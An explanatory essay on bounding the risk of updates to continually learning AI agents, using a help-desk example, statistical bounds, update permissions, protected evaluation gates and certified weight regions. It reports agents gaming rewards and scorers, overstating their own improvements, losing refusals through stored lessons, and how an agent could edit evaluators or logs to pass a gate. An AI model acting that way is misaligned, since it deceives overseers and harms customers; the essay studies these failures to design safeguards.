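# Bounding the risk of updates in continually learning AI agents before they are applied

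## Why a learning agent's updates need checking in advance

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model reads a request, chooses actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund, and carries them out. Developers usually test a fixed version of an agent and then release it. With continual learning, the agent keeps learning after release and its behaviour changes, so customers eventually use a different agent from the one the developers tested. Bounding the risk of an update means setting an upper limit on the harm it can do, under stated assumptions, before applying it. The methods come mostly from sequential decision theory, which studies how to make repeated choices under uncertainty, and from statistical risk control, which uses samples of past behaviour to set limits on future error.

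Suppose an agent answers customer tickets at a company's help desk. It solves 80% of them and makes a harmful error on 0.5%, such as refunding the wrong person or giving out another customer's address. The company will tolerate harmful errors on at most 2% of tickets. Once a week the agent, or the team that runs it, proposes a change based on recent tickets. The company then has to decide whether the current version (the incumbent) or the proposed version (the candidate) will answer the next ticket.

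### What changes when an agent learns

Researchers showed in 1989 that a neural network can overwrite what it has learned when it trains on something new. Work on continual learning long concentrated on that problem, and therefore on the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Agents built on language models have widened the subject, because much of what governs their behaviour sits outside the weights. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 professional tasks, puts both routes into one formula. Write θ for the weights, s for what the agent keeps outside them (memories, skills and other stored information) and e for new experience. One step of learning is then

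(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where U is the rule that turns experience into change. An update is any lasting change to the agent: to its weights, prompt, memory, tools or code, or to the rule U itself.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, by training it on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can ship a new version as often as every five hours, after running it against a suite of tests. This training has gone wrong at least twice. Composer learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded those examples and so never penalized the failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which engineers noticed through monitoring and had to correct by changing the reward.

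In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions after reviewing records of its attempts. GEPA lengthened one prompt from 5 lines to 103, and the pass rate on the practice tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a wider set that mixed in new tasks, the agent with the long prompt passed 54.5%, against 56.8% for the unchanged agent. The added text appeared to contain details copied from the practice tasks. The gap on the wider set is small, and each task ran only twice. The three researchers also work for RELAI.ai, whose own optimiser came first in the comparison.

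An agent can learn through memory without any training. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a bank's customer-support agent with frozen weights on 97 simulated cases, running each case four times. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded and wrote itself a short rule for next time. Its success rate on a single try was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When the agent also received the verified solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company behind the memory system, so an independent replication would be useful, but this kind of learning is already available commercially. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memories. Developers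 can let it write to memory automatically or review the changes first.

For tools, *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a frozen model that picks a skill from a library, uses it, and rewrites the library based on the result. For code, Wang and colleagues let a coding agent edit the control program around the model. One edit that passed their test condensed long terminal output into short summaries, which changes what the model sees before every later decision. The routes also interact. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that training the weights can refine how an agent uses its retained experience, so a weight update may change the effect of memories that were not edited.

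Even so, current agents are not good learners. On the *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, cleared 47.67% of 600 levels, though that score reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as poor learning. But an agent that learns poorly still changes, and those changes matter to the help desk however well the agent learns.

### Why the old test result expires

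A safety evaluation covers only the version that testers examined. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a government institute's report on a model is useful on the assumption that the institute tested the version that ships. Once users' reactions change the model, the report describes a system that is no longer in use. The post gives a hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns, over thousands of conversations, that people who push back against a refusal usually have a legitimate reason. The assistant gradually becomes less likely to refuse, even though no attacker is involved.

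The post counts only weight changes as continual learning, which is too narrow a definition for safety testing. Its reason is that an operator can delete a harmful document from memory but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a fair point about repair, but deletion helps only when somebody knows which entry to delete. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent with frozen weights that gathered lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before the exercise, but only 54.4% when it could see its own lessons. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

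Another of their experiments resembles the help desk. A simulated service agent stored its conversations and the feedback on them for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60 and then collapsed, so an audit at round 50 would have passed it. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Ten queries per checkpoint is a small sample, and the agent ran on a single language model from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents. The mechanism probably still applies to them, because any agent that learns from ratings can receive a high rating for a bad decision.

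Ordinary learning can do similar damage even when no safety issue is involved. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through streams of tasks that changed partway through. In one stream, the early tasks required the agent to ask the user for missing details, and the later ones penalised needless questions. GEPA gained 15.5 percentage points on the early tasks while practising them, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained at the end of the stream, after 50 of the later tasks. A help desk that tested its agent only during the first period would not know that the agent had since lost most of that skill.

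### Why reverting comes too late

Good monitoring and a quick way to restore the old version are worth having, but they help only after an update is in use. Suppose the help desk handles 1,000 tickets a week and adopts a candidate whose true rate of harmful errors is 3%. In the first week, the company can expect about 30 harmful errors, compared with about 5 from the incumbent. Restoring the incumbent the following Monday prevents further errors from the candidate, but it doesn't recover the lost money or make a leaked address private again.

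The restored agent may not return to the old situation either. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses a formal model in which the environment's response depends on the whole history of actions and observations, and an agent can never return to an earlier history. Customers who got an easy refund last week will ask for another, and the incumbent's 0.5% came from tickets written before they had learned to ask.

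An operator who wants to keep what the agent has learned since the fault would rather repair the agent than revert it. The repairs that Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for a model that had retrained its own weights raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

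### Why freezing the agent is no refuge

Behdin and colleagues argue that refusing all updates is not safe either, because conditions change even when the agent does not. They give four sources of change, each easy to find at a help desk. The agent's own actions change its customers, as with the refunds. Conditions change for outside reasons, such as a new product or a holiday rush. The company's goals change when, for instance, a regulator tightens a privacy rule. And some tickets are of a kind that no one foresaw. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separates slow trends from discrete changes of fact, which matters for timing. If the refund policy changes on the first of March, a fixed agent's correct answer becomes wrong that day.

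The argument is a strong reason not to be complacent about the incumbent. How far it supports learning in use depends on whether a trustworthy signal of quality keeps arriving after release, as its proponents openly state. Their best cases have such a signal. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its matching system learn from live outcomes and earned over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor's code-completion system, retrained several times a day, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are gains in performance, not safety, and Lyft first ran extensive experiments that alternated between policies in live service. The refund episode shows what can happen when the signal misleads. Keeping the incumbent also carries a risk, which grows as its test ages, so a sensible check has to compare the candidate with the ageing incumbent. The argument does not make an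 unchecked update the safer choice, and Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continual validation and a fallback policy.

### Risk, regret and certificates

Risk is the expected value of a stated loss. For the help desk, let the loss on a ticket be 1 if the agent makes a harmful error and 0 otherwise. A version's risk is then its long-run rate of harmful errors, which is 0.005 for the incumbent. The risk tolerance, τ, is 0.02. Any harm left out of the loss is also left out of every calculation based on it, so a candidate that writes rude replies can have a risk of zero if the company forgets to count them.

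A baseline policy is a trusted way of behaving whose risk is already known to be acceptable. It can be the version the company tested at release, or simply passing every ticket to human staff. The release version is both baseline and incumbent at first, but after ten adopted updates the incumbent is ten changes away from the tested version.

Regret is how much worse the agent does in total than a stated comparison policy would have done. Over ten weeks of 1,000 tickets each, a baseline that solves 80% would solve 8,000. If the learning agent solves 7,900, its regret is 100 solved tickets, and if it solves 8,300, its regret is minus 300. Low regret on solved tickets doesn't imply low risk. For example, an agent that refunds everybody might close more tickets than the baseline while making harmful errors on 3% of them.

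A certificate is a proof or statistical statement that an update meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. For this week's candidate, the certificate might be that the rate of harmful errors is below 2%, with 95% confidence, provided that future tickets resemble the tested ones.

### What 1,000 tickets can show

The 95% in that sentence describes the testing procedure. If the company used the procedure many times, the upper limit would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of uses. The 95% doesn't mean that this particular candidate has a 95% chance of being safe.

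The simplest way to get such a limit is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let n be the number of test tickets, each with a loss between 0 and 1, let r be the average loss on them, and let R be the true risk. If the tickets are independent draws from the same population, then for any margin ε above zero

P(R ≥ r + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the chance that the sample flatters the candidate by ε or more. To hold that chance to α, set the right side equal to α and solve for the margin:

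ε = √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

With α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, ln(20) is about 3.0 and ε is about 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The margin is one-sided because the company is only worried that the true rate is higher than the sample rate.

If a candidate makes 5 harmful errors in 1,000 tickets, its observed rate is 0.5%, but the company can use the inequality to claim only that the true rate is below 4.4%. Even with no errors, the limit would be 3.9%, nearly twice the 2% tolerance. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tickets, halving it takes four times as many. Lowering the limit to 2% for a candidate with an observed rate of 0.5% would take about 6,660 tickets. At 1,000 tickets a week, that is more than six weeks of traffic, but a new candidate arrives every week.

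This weakness comes partly from the inequality, which uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. It therefore allows for losses that vary as much as possible, whereas harmful errors are rare, so their loss varies little. For 5 errors in 1,000, an exact calculation for rare yes-or-no events gives an upper limit on the true error rate of about 1.05%, well within the tolerance. Hoeffding's margin is less excessive for the solve rate, which is far from zero. If the agent solves 800 of 1,000 tickets, the inequality supports the claim that the true rate is above 76.1%.

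No formula can make up for assumptions that don't hold. Tickets are not independent when one outage produces 300 of them in an afternoon. The test and live tickets come from different populations if the test ran in June and the candidate goes live for the December rush. And if the team tried twenty candidates on the same 1,000 tickets and chose the best, its score is partly due to luck, which the calculation ignores.

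### Three decisions

Even with a test it trusts, the company has three decisions to make. One is which updates to allow at all. For example, it may let the agent add notes about product faults but forbid any change to the code that checks a customer's identity, however well the change scores on the test. The company can decide this before any candidate update exists by issuing an update permission, which authorizes some updates and limits what may change, how far, for how long and at what risk.

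Judging whether this week's candidate is acceptable requires evidence about that candidate. The gate is the rule for adopting the candidate or keeping the incumbent, and a false acceptance occurs when the gate adopts a candidate that fails the requirement.

A long series of updates can do too much harm in total even if each one looks acceptable. If each weekly update raises the rate of harmful errors by 0.1 percentage points, too small a change to detect in 1,000 tickets, the help desk goes from 0.5% to its 2% limit in fifteen weeks. The probability that the gate wrongly accepts at least one update also grows as it checks more of them. An error budget limits the probability of any false acceptance over the whole series, and a regret bound limits the total loss relative to the baseline.

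## What a limited permission to update specifies

An update permission lets the help desk rule out some updates before testing them. No field has settled what such a permission must contain. Security researchers ask whether a user's authorization of an agent still holds after the agent changes, theorists write about sets of admissible updates, and engineers who build self-improving agents mostly publish a list of files the agent can't edit. Together, their work supports the four limits already named (what may change, how far, for how long or how many times, and at what risk) and adds a fifth term specifying who may widen those limits.

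### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

The most detailed model comes from computer security. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider a coding agent that a user has authorized to diagnose a test failure. The agent later replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network. If the authorization still applies, the changed agent has powers that the user granted after looking only at the earlier version.

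In their model, a grant fixes a ceiling, B, which is the set of outside effects the agent may ever have under that grant. It also fixes a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives. When someone proposes that the agent hold a set of powers P′, a monitor outside the agent computes

P = P′ ∩ B,

so the agent gets only the proposed powers that also lie under the ceiling. Its powers can shrink at any time. They can grow, up to the ceiling, when the evidence meets a condition written into the grant. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling itself. If the agent undergoes a kind of change that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action would have been under the ceiling.

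Suppose the help desk's ceiling includes refunds of up to $50 and excludes giving out an address. After a good month, the agent might be allowed to issue refunds of $50 instead of $20, but no record of success would raise its limit above $50. If the list of survivable changes includes new notes but not new language models, replacing the model suspends the grant, even if the replacement would issue the same refunds.

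Zhang and Zhang prove that under these rules no change to the agent can cause an effect outside the ceiling. Every effect of an action lies within what the action requested, every approved request lies within the agent's current powers, and those powers lie within B. The proof assumes that the monitor checks every protected action, that tools have no effects beyond those the monitor attributes to them, that helper agents get no more authority than the ceiling allows, and that the agent can't alter the monitor. The assumption about tools looks the most fragile in practice. If someone rewrites the refund tool to also email a receipt showing the account holder's address, the monitor still registers only a refund.

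The ceiling limits the kind of effect an agent can have, but not how often it happens. An agent could wrongly issue a thousand $50 refunds without crossing the ceiling, unless the grant also sets a budget. The help desk therefore needs a limit on risk as well.

### The set of admissible updates

A ceiling on actions leaves open what the agent may learn. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, puts a limit on the learning itself. An agent that acts for someone holds a mandate, J, which is a record of its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints that the person can revoke. Write S for the agent's state (including its memory, its intentions and its constraints), θ for its learned parameters, o for what it has newly observed, b for what it did and r for the result. Ferreira's condition on learning is

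(Sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) = U(Sₜ, θₜ, oₜ₊₁, bₜ, rₜ) ∈ A(Sₜ, θₜ, Jₜ, rₜ).

As before, U is the rule that turns experience into change, and the new part, A, is the set of admissible updates. The learning process can select updates only from A and can't add to it. Changing the agent's authority, the scope of its delegation or its hard constraints requires someone's explicit approval, so the learning process can't revise its own limits. Ferreira also wants a record of each update's source and, where possible, a way to undo the update.

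This definition comes with no experiments and no way to decide whether a given update belongs to A. The company can check a change to written notes by comparing two files, but nobody can tell by looking at a billion new weights whether the model still follows a privacy rule. For weight updates, the company needs either a proof covering a whole region of weights or a test on fresh data.

A second weakness is that Ferreira defines the set A from the agent's current state, so A changes as the agent learns. A series of updates, each admissible at the time, can leave the agent in a state the company would never have allowed it to reach in one update.

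There is little disagreement that a person must approve any widening of the limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets a learning event raise or lower what an agent is able to do, but not change the ceiling on its authority, which the responsible person sets. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied agents, requires a signature for any widening and an audit trail for everything else. The drawback is that people have to keep signing. Zhang and Zhang warn that a narrow grant eventually blocks useful work or produces so many requests for confirmation that users stop reading them.

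### Bounded and unbounded updates

One way to stop the slow drift is to measure the limit on updates from a fixed version of the agent. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from a series on learning agents, calls updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested extensively before release, and bounded if the agent stays within some distance of that version. The post treats boundedness as a matter of degree and distinguishes it from legibility, which is whether a person can read what the agent has learned. It considers updates that are both unbounded and illegible by far the most dangerous.

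An update written in readable text can still change an agent's behaviour a lot. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested kept its lessons as text, and those lessons made it far less likely to refuse harmful requests. A limit on the length of the text would not have bounded that change.

Suppose instead that the help desk measures the distance between two versions of the agent as the share of a fixed set of test tickets on which they act differently. If each update may change the agent's action on at most 2% of those tickets, then after k updates the agent may differ from the tested version on up to 2k% of them, or 52% after 26 weekly updates. To bound the total change, the permission must therefore also limit the number of updates or cap the distance from the tested version directly.

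Allowances for harm add up in the same way. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that revise their harness, the software that runs a model's tools, memory and instructions. If update u may raise the expected loss on an earlier kind of task by at most εᵤ, the total rise after several updates is at most the sum of these allowances. Spread over ten updates, the help desk's room below its limit allows each update a rise of 0.15 percentage points. The company can write that number into a permission, but a weekly test can't detect rises that small, so the gate should also check every candidate against the fixed 2% limit.

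There is a more theoretical reason to limit the number of proposals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when the proposed programs are unrestricted and may refer to themselves, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other change. With a finite number of proposals and a bounded evaluation, a gate can check everything. Its guarantee then covers only the score on that bounded evaluation, which can rise in every round while true performance falls.

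Researchers also use "bounded" in another sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) uses "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and "open-ended self-improvement" for improvement in which the criteria can change too. An agent can be bounded in this sense and still drift a long way from the version the company tested. When a vendor describes its updates as bounded, the company should ask which sense the vendor means.

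### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

Any limits the company picks work only if the agent can't edit the things that enforce them. Four of these things need separate mention because an agent could defeat the check by editing any one of them.

The evaluator determines what counts as a harmful error. If the agent can revise the evaluator, refunds to the wrong person might no longer count, and the measured error rate would fall even though nothing had changed for customers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about agents that modify their own acceptance criteria. Letting the agent grade its own changes is no better. In an experiment from *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent claimed in every cycle that its change was an improvement, so a gate that relied on these claims accepted nearly everything.

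The company uses the confirmation data, which are tickets drawn after the candidate is fixed, to decide whether to adopt the candidate. If an agent can read these tickets, it can store the answers in its memory. It can also pick easy tickets if it is able to choose them.

The test code runs the candidate and counts the errors. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their own code while searching for mathematical proofs. The final score does not depend on what the agents report about their success. A fixed program rechecks each proof, and the system records any tampering with the checker's files and reverses or rejects it.

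The budget records show how many tests the company has run and how much of the permitted error it has used. Suppose an unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the agent can delete failed attempts and try again on new tickets, the chance of at least one pass in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A company can easily hand over one of these by accident. Wei and colleagues list seven functions of a harness, and one of them, execution infrastructure, includes permissions, approvals and logs. A company that lets an agent "improve its harness" without further detail has therefore also let it change the approval system. Wei and colleagues forbid changes to the final assessment and its records, and they want separate safeguards for what the agent may do while running. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for agents that extend their own software, goes further by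 putting the evaluation criteria under a separate grant to a different holder.

People still have to change the evaluator sometimes, for example when the company starts counting a new kind of error as harmful. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes running the old and new evaluators on the same frozen candidates, alongside a protected reference, to see which decisions would change and whether the new decisions agree with independent outcomes. This is sensible even when the people making the change have no reason to cheat.

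### What happened in guarded loops

Several teams built agents with these protections in 2026. Their reports support the engineering more than they support any claim about safety.

*Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (Ma and Wu, 2026) tests the strictest version in a simulator where a controller trains a robot to fold shirts. The system fixes the goal, the compute budget, the identity of the evaluation set and the conditions for release, and stores a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The controller may only pick improvements from a catalogue. Ordinary code, not the controller, decides how large each improvement is and keeps every setting within a permitted range.

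In the simulator, the system reached its target in all 50 runs when it could pick from the catalogue between rounds of training, and in none of 50 when it couldn't. But Ma and Wu had calibrated the simulator so that choices from the catalogue could reach the target, so the result shows only that the system can get there by making those choices. The guard passed all 176 of its test cases, most of which were attempts to slip in a protected setting under a different spelling or position.

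In crash tests, Ma and Wu interrupted the system at 24 points in each of ten runs. It recovered the right final state all 240 times, but in 30 cases it called the planner twice. The second call did no damage because their planner gives the same answer each time. A live language model may give a different answer on the second call, so the help desk's actual update might not match its records. The system also can't detect tampering by someone who rewrites the whole history and recomputes the hashes.

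*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), which used real language models on research problems, divides the system into a protected kernel and an editable part. The agent can edit its prompts, tools, skills and memory. The kernel holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the spending limits and the gate. An edit may touch at most 12 files, may not lower the score by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, and may not cost more than 1.5 times as much as the incumbent. An edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 is held for human review, because a gain that large is suspicious.

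The gate evaluated one update that the system had written for itself, consisting of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the gate rejected the update because it cost 2.02 times as much as the incumbent. All of Ganesan's reported discoveries came from the unmodified agent. This was a single trial by one researcher, and he fairly concludes that he doesn't yet have evidence that the system improves itself.

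His numbers would be dangerous at a help desk. If a candidate raised the rate of harmful errors from 0.5% to 3%, the share of tickets without a harmful error would fall by only 2.5 points, which is within the 0.03 allowance. Because the gate compares each candidate with the latest incumbent, it could accept several such losses in a row.

Protecting the scorers didn't make them accurate. Agents exploited loose scoring rules four times, usually within one iteration. On a task that rewarded the smallest network able to add numbers, one agent reduced its counted parameters to one in two and a half minutes by rewriting four of its weights as constants in the code. In another run, the agent that set up the task entered the scoring range backwards, so a record-breaking answer would have scored lower than an ordinary one, and the automatic checks did not detect the error. *Evolutionary Safety of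 Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluator that changes over time from a fixed evaluator that is biased from the start. Locking the scoring file helps only with the first problem.

Ganesan also rewrote some of the agent's search strategies by hand. Those changes mattered more than any the agent made to itself, but they never went through the gate. Weekly updates at the help desk may come from the agent or from the team that runs it, and the permission should cover both.

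*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the real case closest to the help desk, a customer-service agent for a food-delivery business in seven regions. The system retrains the weights of an in-house model on its own mistakes. When it traces a mistake to a tool or a written procedure, the staff responsible for that component fix it separately. Training and evaluation cases come from different sources. A new version has to match the deployed one on a combined score from tests frozen beforehand. It also has to do well in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, the outside model it was meant to replace, and a person has to approve it.

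Over five rounds, the share of cases that the inspection process judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because Jiang and colleagues were assessing their own company's product and an outside model did much of the inspecting. Their starting version completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model but also produced more confirmed failures. A help desk that combines solved tickets and harmful errors into one average score could adopt a version like this, so it should set a separate limit on harmful errors.

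### Permissions in law

Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that AI regulation often treats a model as a finished product, and that continual learning makes responsibility harder to assign. He imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool gradually teaches it to discriminate, although neither the developer nor the insurance agent intended it. One option he raises is to regulate how developers allow their models to change.

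American medical device law already allows something like a limited permission to update. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application for each one. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules.

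Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn. Providers must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A help desk for ordinary customers would probably fall outside the high-risk category, which covers areas such as hiring and credit.

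Under both laws, a manufacturer can't widen its own permission after seeing good results. Statistics are still needed, and statisticians have studied how errors accumulate under different approval policies for medical software.

### A permission for the help desk

The help desk could write its permission on one page.

| Term | What the company signs |
|---|---|
| May change | The agent's notes about product faults and delivery delays |
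| May not change | Weights, standing instructions, tools, refund limits, identity checks, the learning rule, and anything the gate uses |
| How far | At most 5 notes per update, of up to 60 words each, and never more than 30 notes beyond the release version |
| How long | Ten updates or twelve weeks, whichever ends first |
| Risk | Harmful errors below 2% of tickets, with at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance across the ten updates |
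| Who may widen it | The head of support and the security lead together, though either may suspend it alone |

When the permission runs out, the incumbent stays in use and learning stops until the company signs a new one.

Suppose this week's candidate adds a note that kettles sold in May have a faulty lid and that customers can order a free replacement. The permission allows notes of this kind and length, so the candidate goes to the gate, where it can still fail the test.

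Another candidate update skips the identity question for returning customers, and in trials it solves 86% of tickets instead of 80%. The company rejects it without considering the score, because identity checks are on the list of things an update may not change.

The loophole is a note that reads: "Customers who report the faulty lid are nearly always genuine, so treat them as verified." The note concerns a product fault and has fewer than 60 words, but it switches off the identity check for anyone who reports a faulty kettle lid. The company can close this particular loophole by enforcing the check in the payment and address systems, where the agent's notes can't affect it. This applies Zhang and Zhang's ceiling to effects instead of files.

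A milder version also gets past the ceiling. The note could tell the agent to refund these customers without looking up the order, which the agent has the authority to do because each refund is under $50. Suppose kettle complaints make up 1% of tickets and half of these refunds go to people who never bought a kettle. The overall rate of harmful errors then rises from 0.5% to about 1%, which is still within the tolerance, so the gate would be right to accept the update under the terms the company signed.

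A separate risk limit for each kind of ticket would catch this in principle, but a test on 1,000 tickets would include only about ten kettle complaints. Even if the agent handled all ten correctly, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for kettle complaints would be about 26%. If a note tells the agent whom to trust or when to pay, the company would do better to have a person read it before it reaches the gate.

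## Certifying a safe region of model parameters

The help desk's permission rules out changes to the model's weights, which nobody can check by reading them. A company that retrains its model every week could test each new version, or it could do most of the checking once by proving that every setting of the weights within some region meets the requirement and then keeping all later training inside that region. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for neural networks.

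### A region in which every version is acceptable

Write θ for the current weights and R(θ) for the risk of the agent that uses them. An update mechanism, M, is any training procedure that takes the current weights and a dataset D and returns a change to the weights. The mechanism is safe at tolerance τ if

R(θ + M(θ, D)) ≤ τ for every dataset D.

"Every dataset" includes mislabelled tickets and tickets that an attacker wrote. The definition does not require the agent to learn the new material, so a mechanism that never changes the weights satisfies it. If the incumbent already exceeds the tolerance, no mechanism can satisfy the definition, because training on an empty dataset leaves the weights unchanged.

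To build a mechanism that can learn something, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a locally invariant domain. This is a connected set T of weight settings that contains θ and in which every setting has a risk of at most τ. Training can then propose whatever it likes. If the proposal falls outside T, the system projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest point in T. The set that contains only θ qualifies but leaves no room to learn, so the problem is to

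maximise the size of T, subject to R(θ′) ≤ τ for every θ′ in T.

The best weights in a larger region are at least as good for a new task as the best weights in a smaller region inside it.

A certified region addresses the slow drift that was a problem for the help desk's permission. The region stays fixed while the agent's parameters change within it, so a hundred small updates can't add up to a version outside it.

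### A case with two weights

Suppose a company uses a tiny model to decide whether refund requests are genuine. The model has two weights, w = (2, 1), and gives a request with features (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A positive score means "genuine". The company knows that two past requests, with features (1, 1) and (1, −1), were genuine. They score 3 and 1, and both scores must stay positive.

If each weight may move up or down by up to h, either score can fall by at most 2h. The lower score is 1, so both scores stay positive as long as h is below 0.5. With h = 0.4, the safe region is a box in which the first weight runs from 1.6 to 2.4 and the second from 0.6 to 1.4, and the lowest score in the box is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

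This week's training produces the update (−0.9, +0.3), which would change the weights to (1.1, 1.3). The second request would then score −0.2, and the model would wrongly reject it. Projecting the update onto the box limits each weight separately. The first weight may fall by only 0.4, and the second may rise by the full 0.3, so the update becomes (−0.4, +0.3). With weights of (1.6, 1.3), the requests score 2.9 and 0.3, and the model still decides both correctly.

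The box also blocks harmless updates. Raising both weights by 1 gives (3, 2), and the requests then score 5 and 1. The second score depends only on the difference between the weights, so it doesn't change when they rise together. A box can't follow that diagonal, but a zonotope, the shape a linear map makes when it stretches and slants a box, could do so with more computation.

Suppose the company adopts (1.6, 1.3) and starts selling a new product. A genuine request about it has the features (−1, 2) and scores 1.0. A box of 0.3 in each direction around the new weights keeps that score positive. To protect the old requests as well, later updates must stay where the two boxes overlap, which is 1.6 to 1.9 for the first weight and 1.0 to 1.4 for the second. This reduces the region's area from 0.64 to 0.12. In general, the region for several tasks is the intersection of their separate regions,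 so a new task can shrink it but never enlarge it. If the company keeps some examples from the old tasks, it can instead compute a new region for all the tasks together around the newest weights.

### Finding the box in a real network

In a network with many layers, finding the largest safe region is intractable if the region can have any shape. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore consider only simple shapes, such as boxes and zonotopes, and replace the exact worst case with an estimate that never understates it.

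For boxes, interval bound propagation gives the estimate. It goes through the network layer by layer for one ticket, computing the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, given the ranges of the weights and of the units in the previous layer. It then assumes the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest possible score for every wrong one. If the right answer still scores highest, every setting in the box gets that ticket right. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

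A second procedure searches for the widest box. Let a stand for the ranges of all the weights, and let b(a) be the average worst-case loss over the sample tickets. The procedure works on

L(a, λ) = size(a) + λ(τ − b(a)),

where λ, which can't be negative, acts as a price for exceeding the tolerance. It adjusts the ranges to raise L, then raises λ if b(a) is above τ or lowers it if there is room to spare, and repeats the two steps. Mathematicians call this a primal-dual method. Both steps need a loss that changes smoothly, and "right or wrong" doesn't, so the search uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer. When the search stops, the researchers check the resulting box against the true requirement. A bad search can therefore produce a useless box, but it can't produce a false certificate.

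Smaller boxes from early in the search left more room for learning the next task than the largest box did. As the search went on, it widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output and kept the weights that mattered most almost fixed. The researchers therefore save boxes throughout the search and, during later training, project the weights onto the box that best suits the new data.

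### From a sample to all tickets

The proof so far covers the sample tickets, but the company cares about future ones. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a margin from the tolerance. For a sample of n tickets and an error probability of α, the box passes if

b(a) ≤ τ − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 tickets and α = 0.05, this margin is larger than the help desk's whole tolerance, so no box can pass, not even one that contains only the incumbent. The exact calculation for rare events works here too, because each ticket either passes under every setting in the box or fails under at least one. If at most 12 of the 1,000 tickets fail under any setting, the 95% upper limit on the worst-case failure rate is just under 2%.

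The company has to choose the box before it samples those tickets. The paper asks for held-out data, but the pseudocode in its appendix uses the same dataset for training and for computing the region. A company that followed the pseudocode literally would repeat the mistake of choosing the best of twenty candidates on one test and then trusting the winner's score on that same test.

If done properly, a single certificate covers any number of later updates that stay in the box. The 5% chance of error applies once, to the worst case over the whole box, whereas a weekly test adds a new chance of error each time. This is probably the strongest argument for the method. The guarantee holds only while tickets keep coming from the same population.

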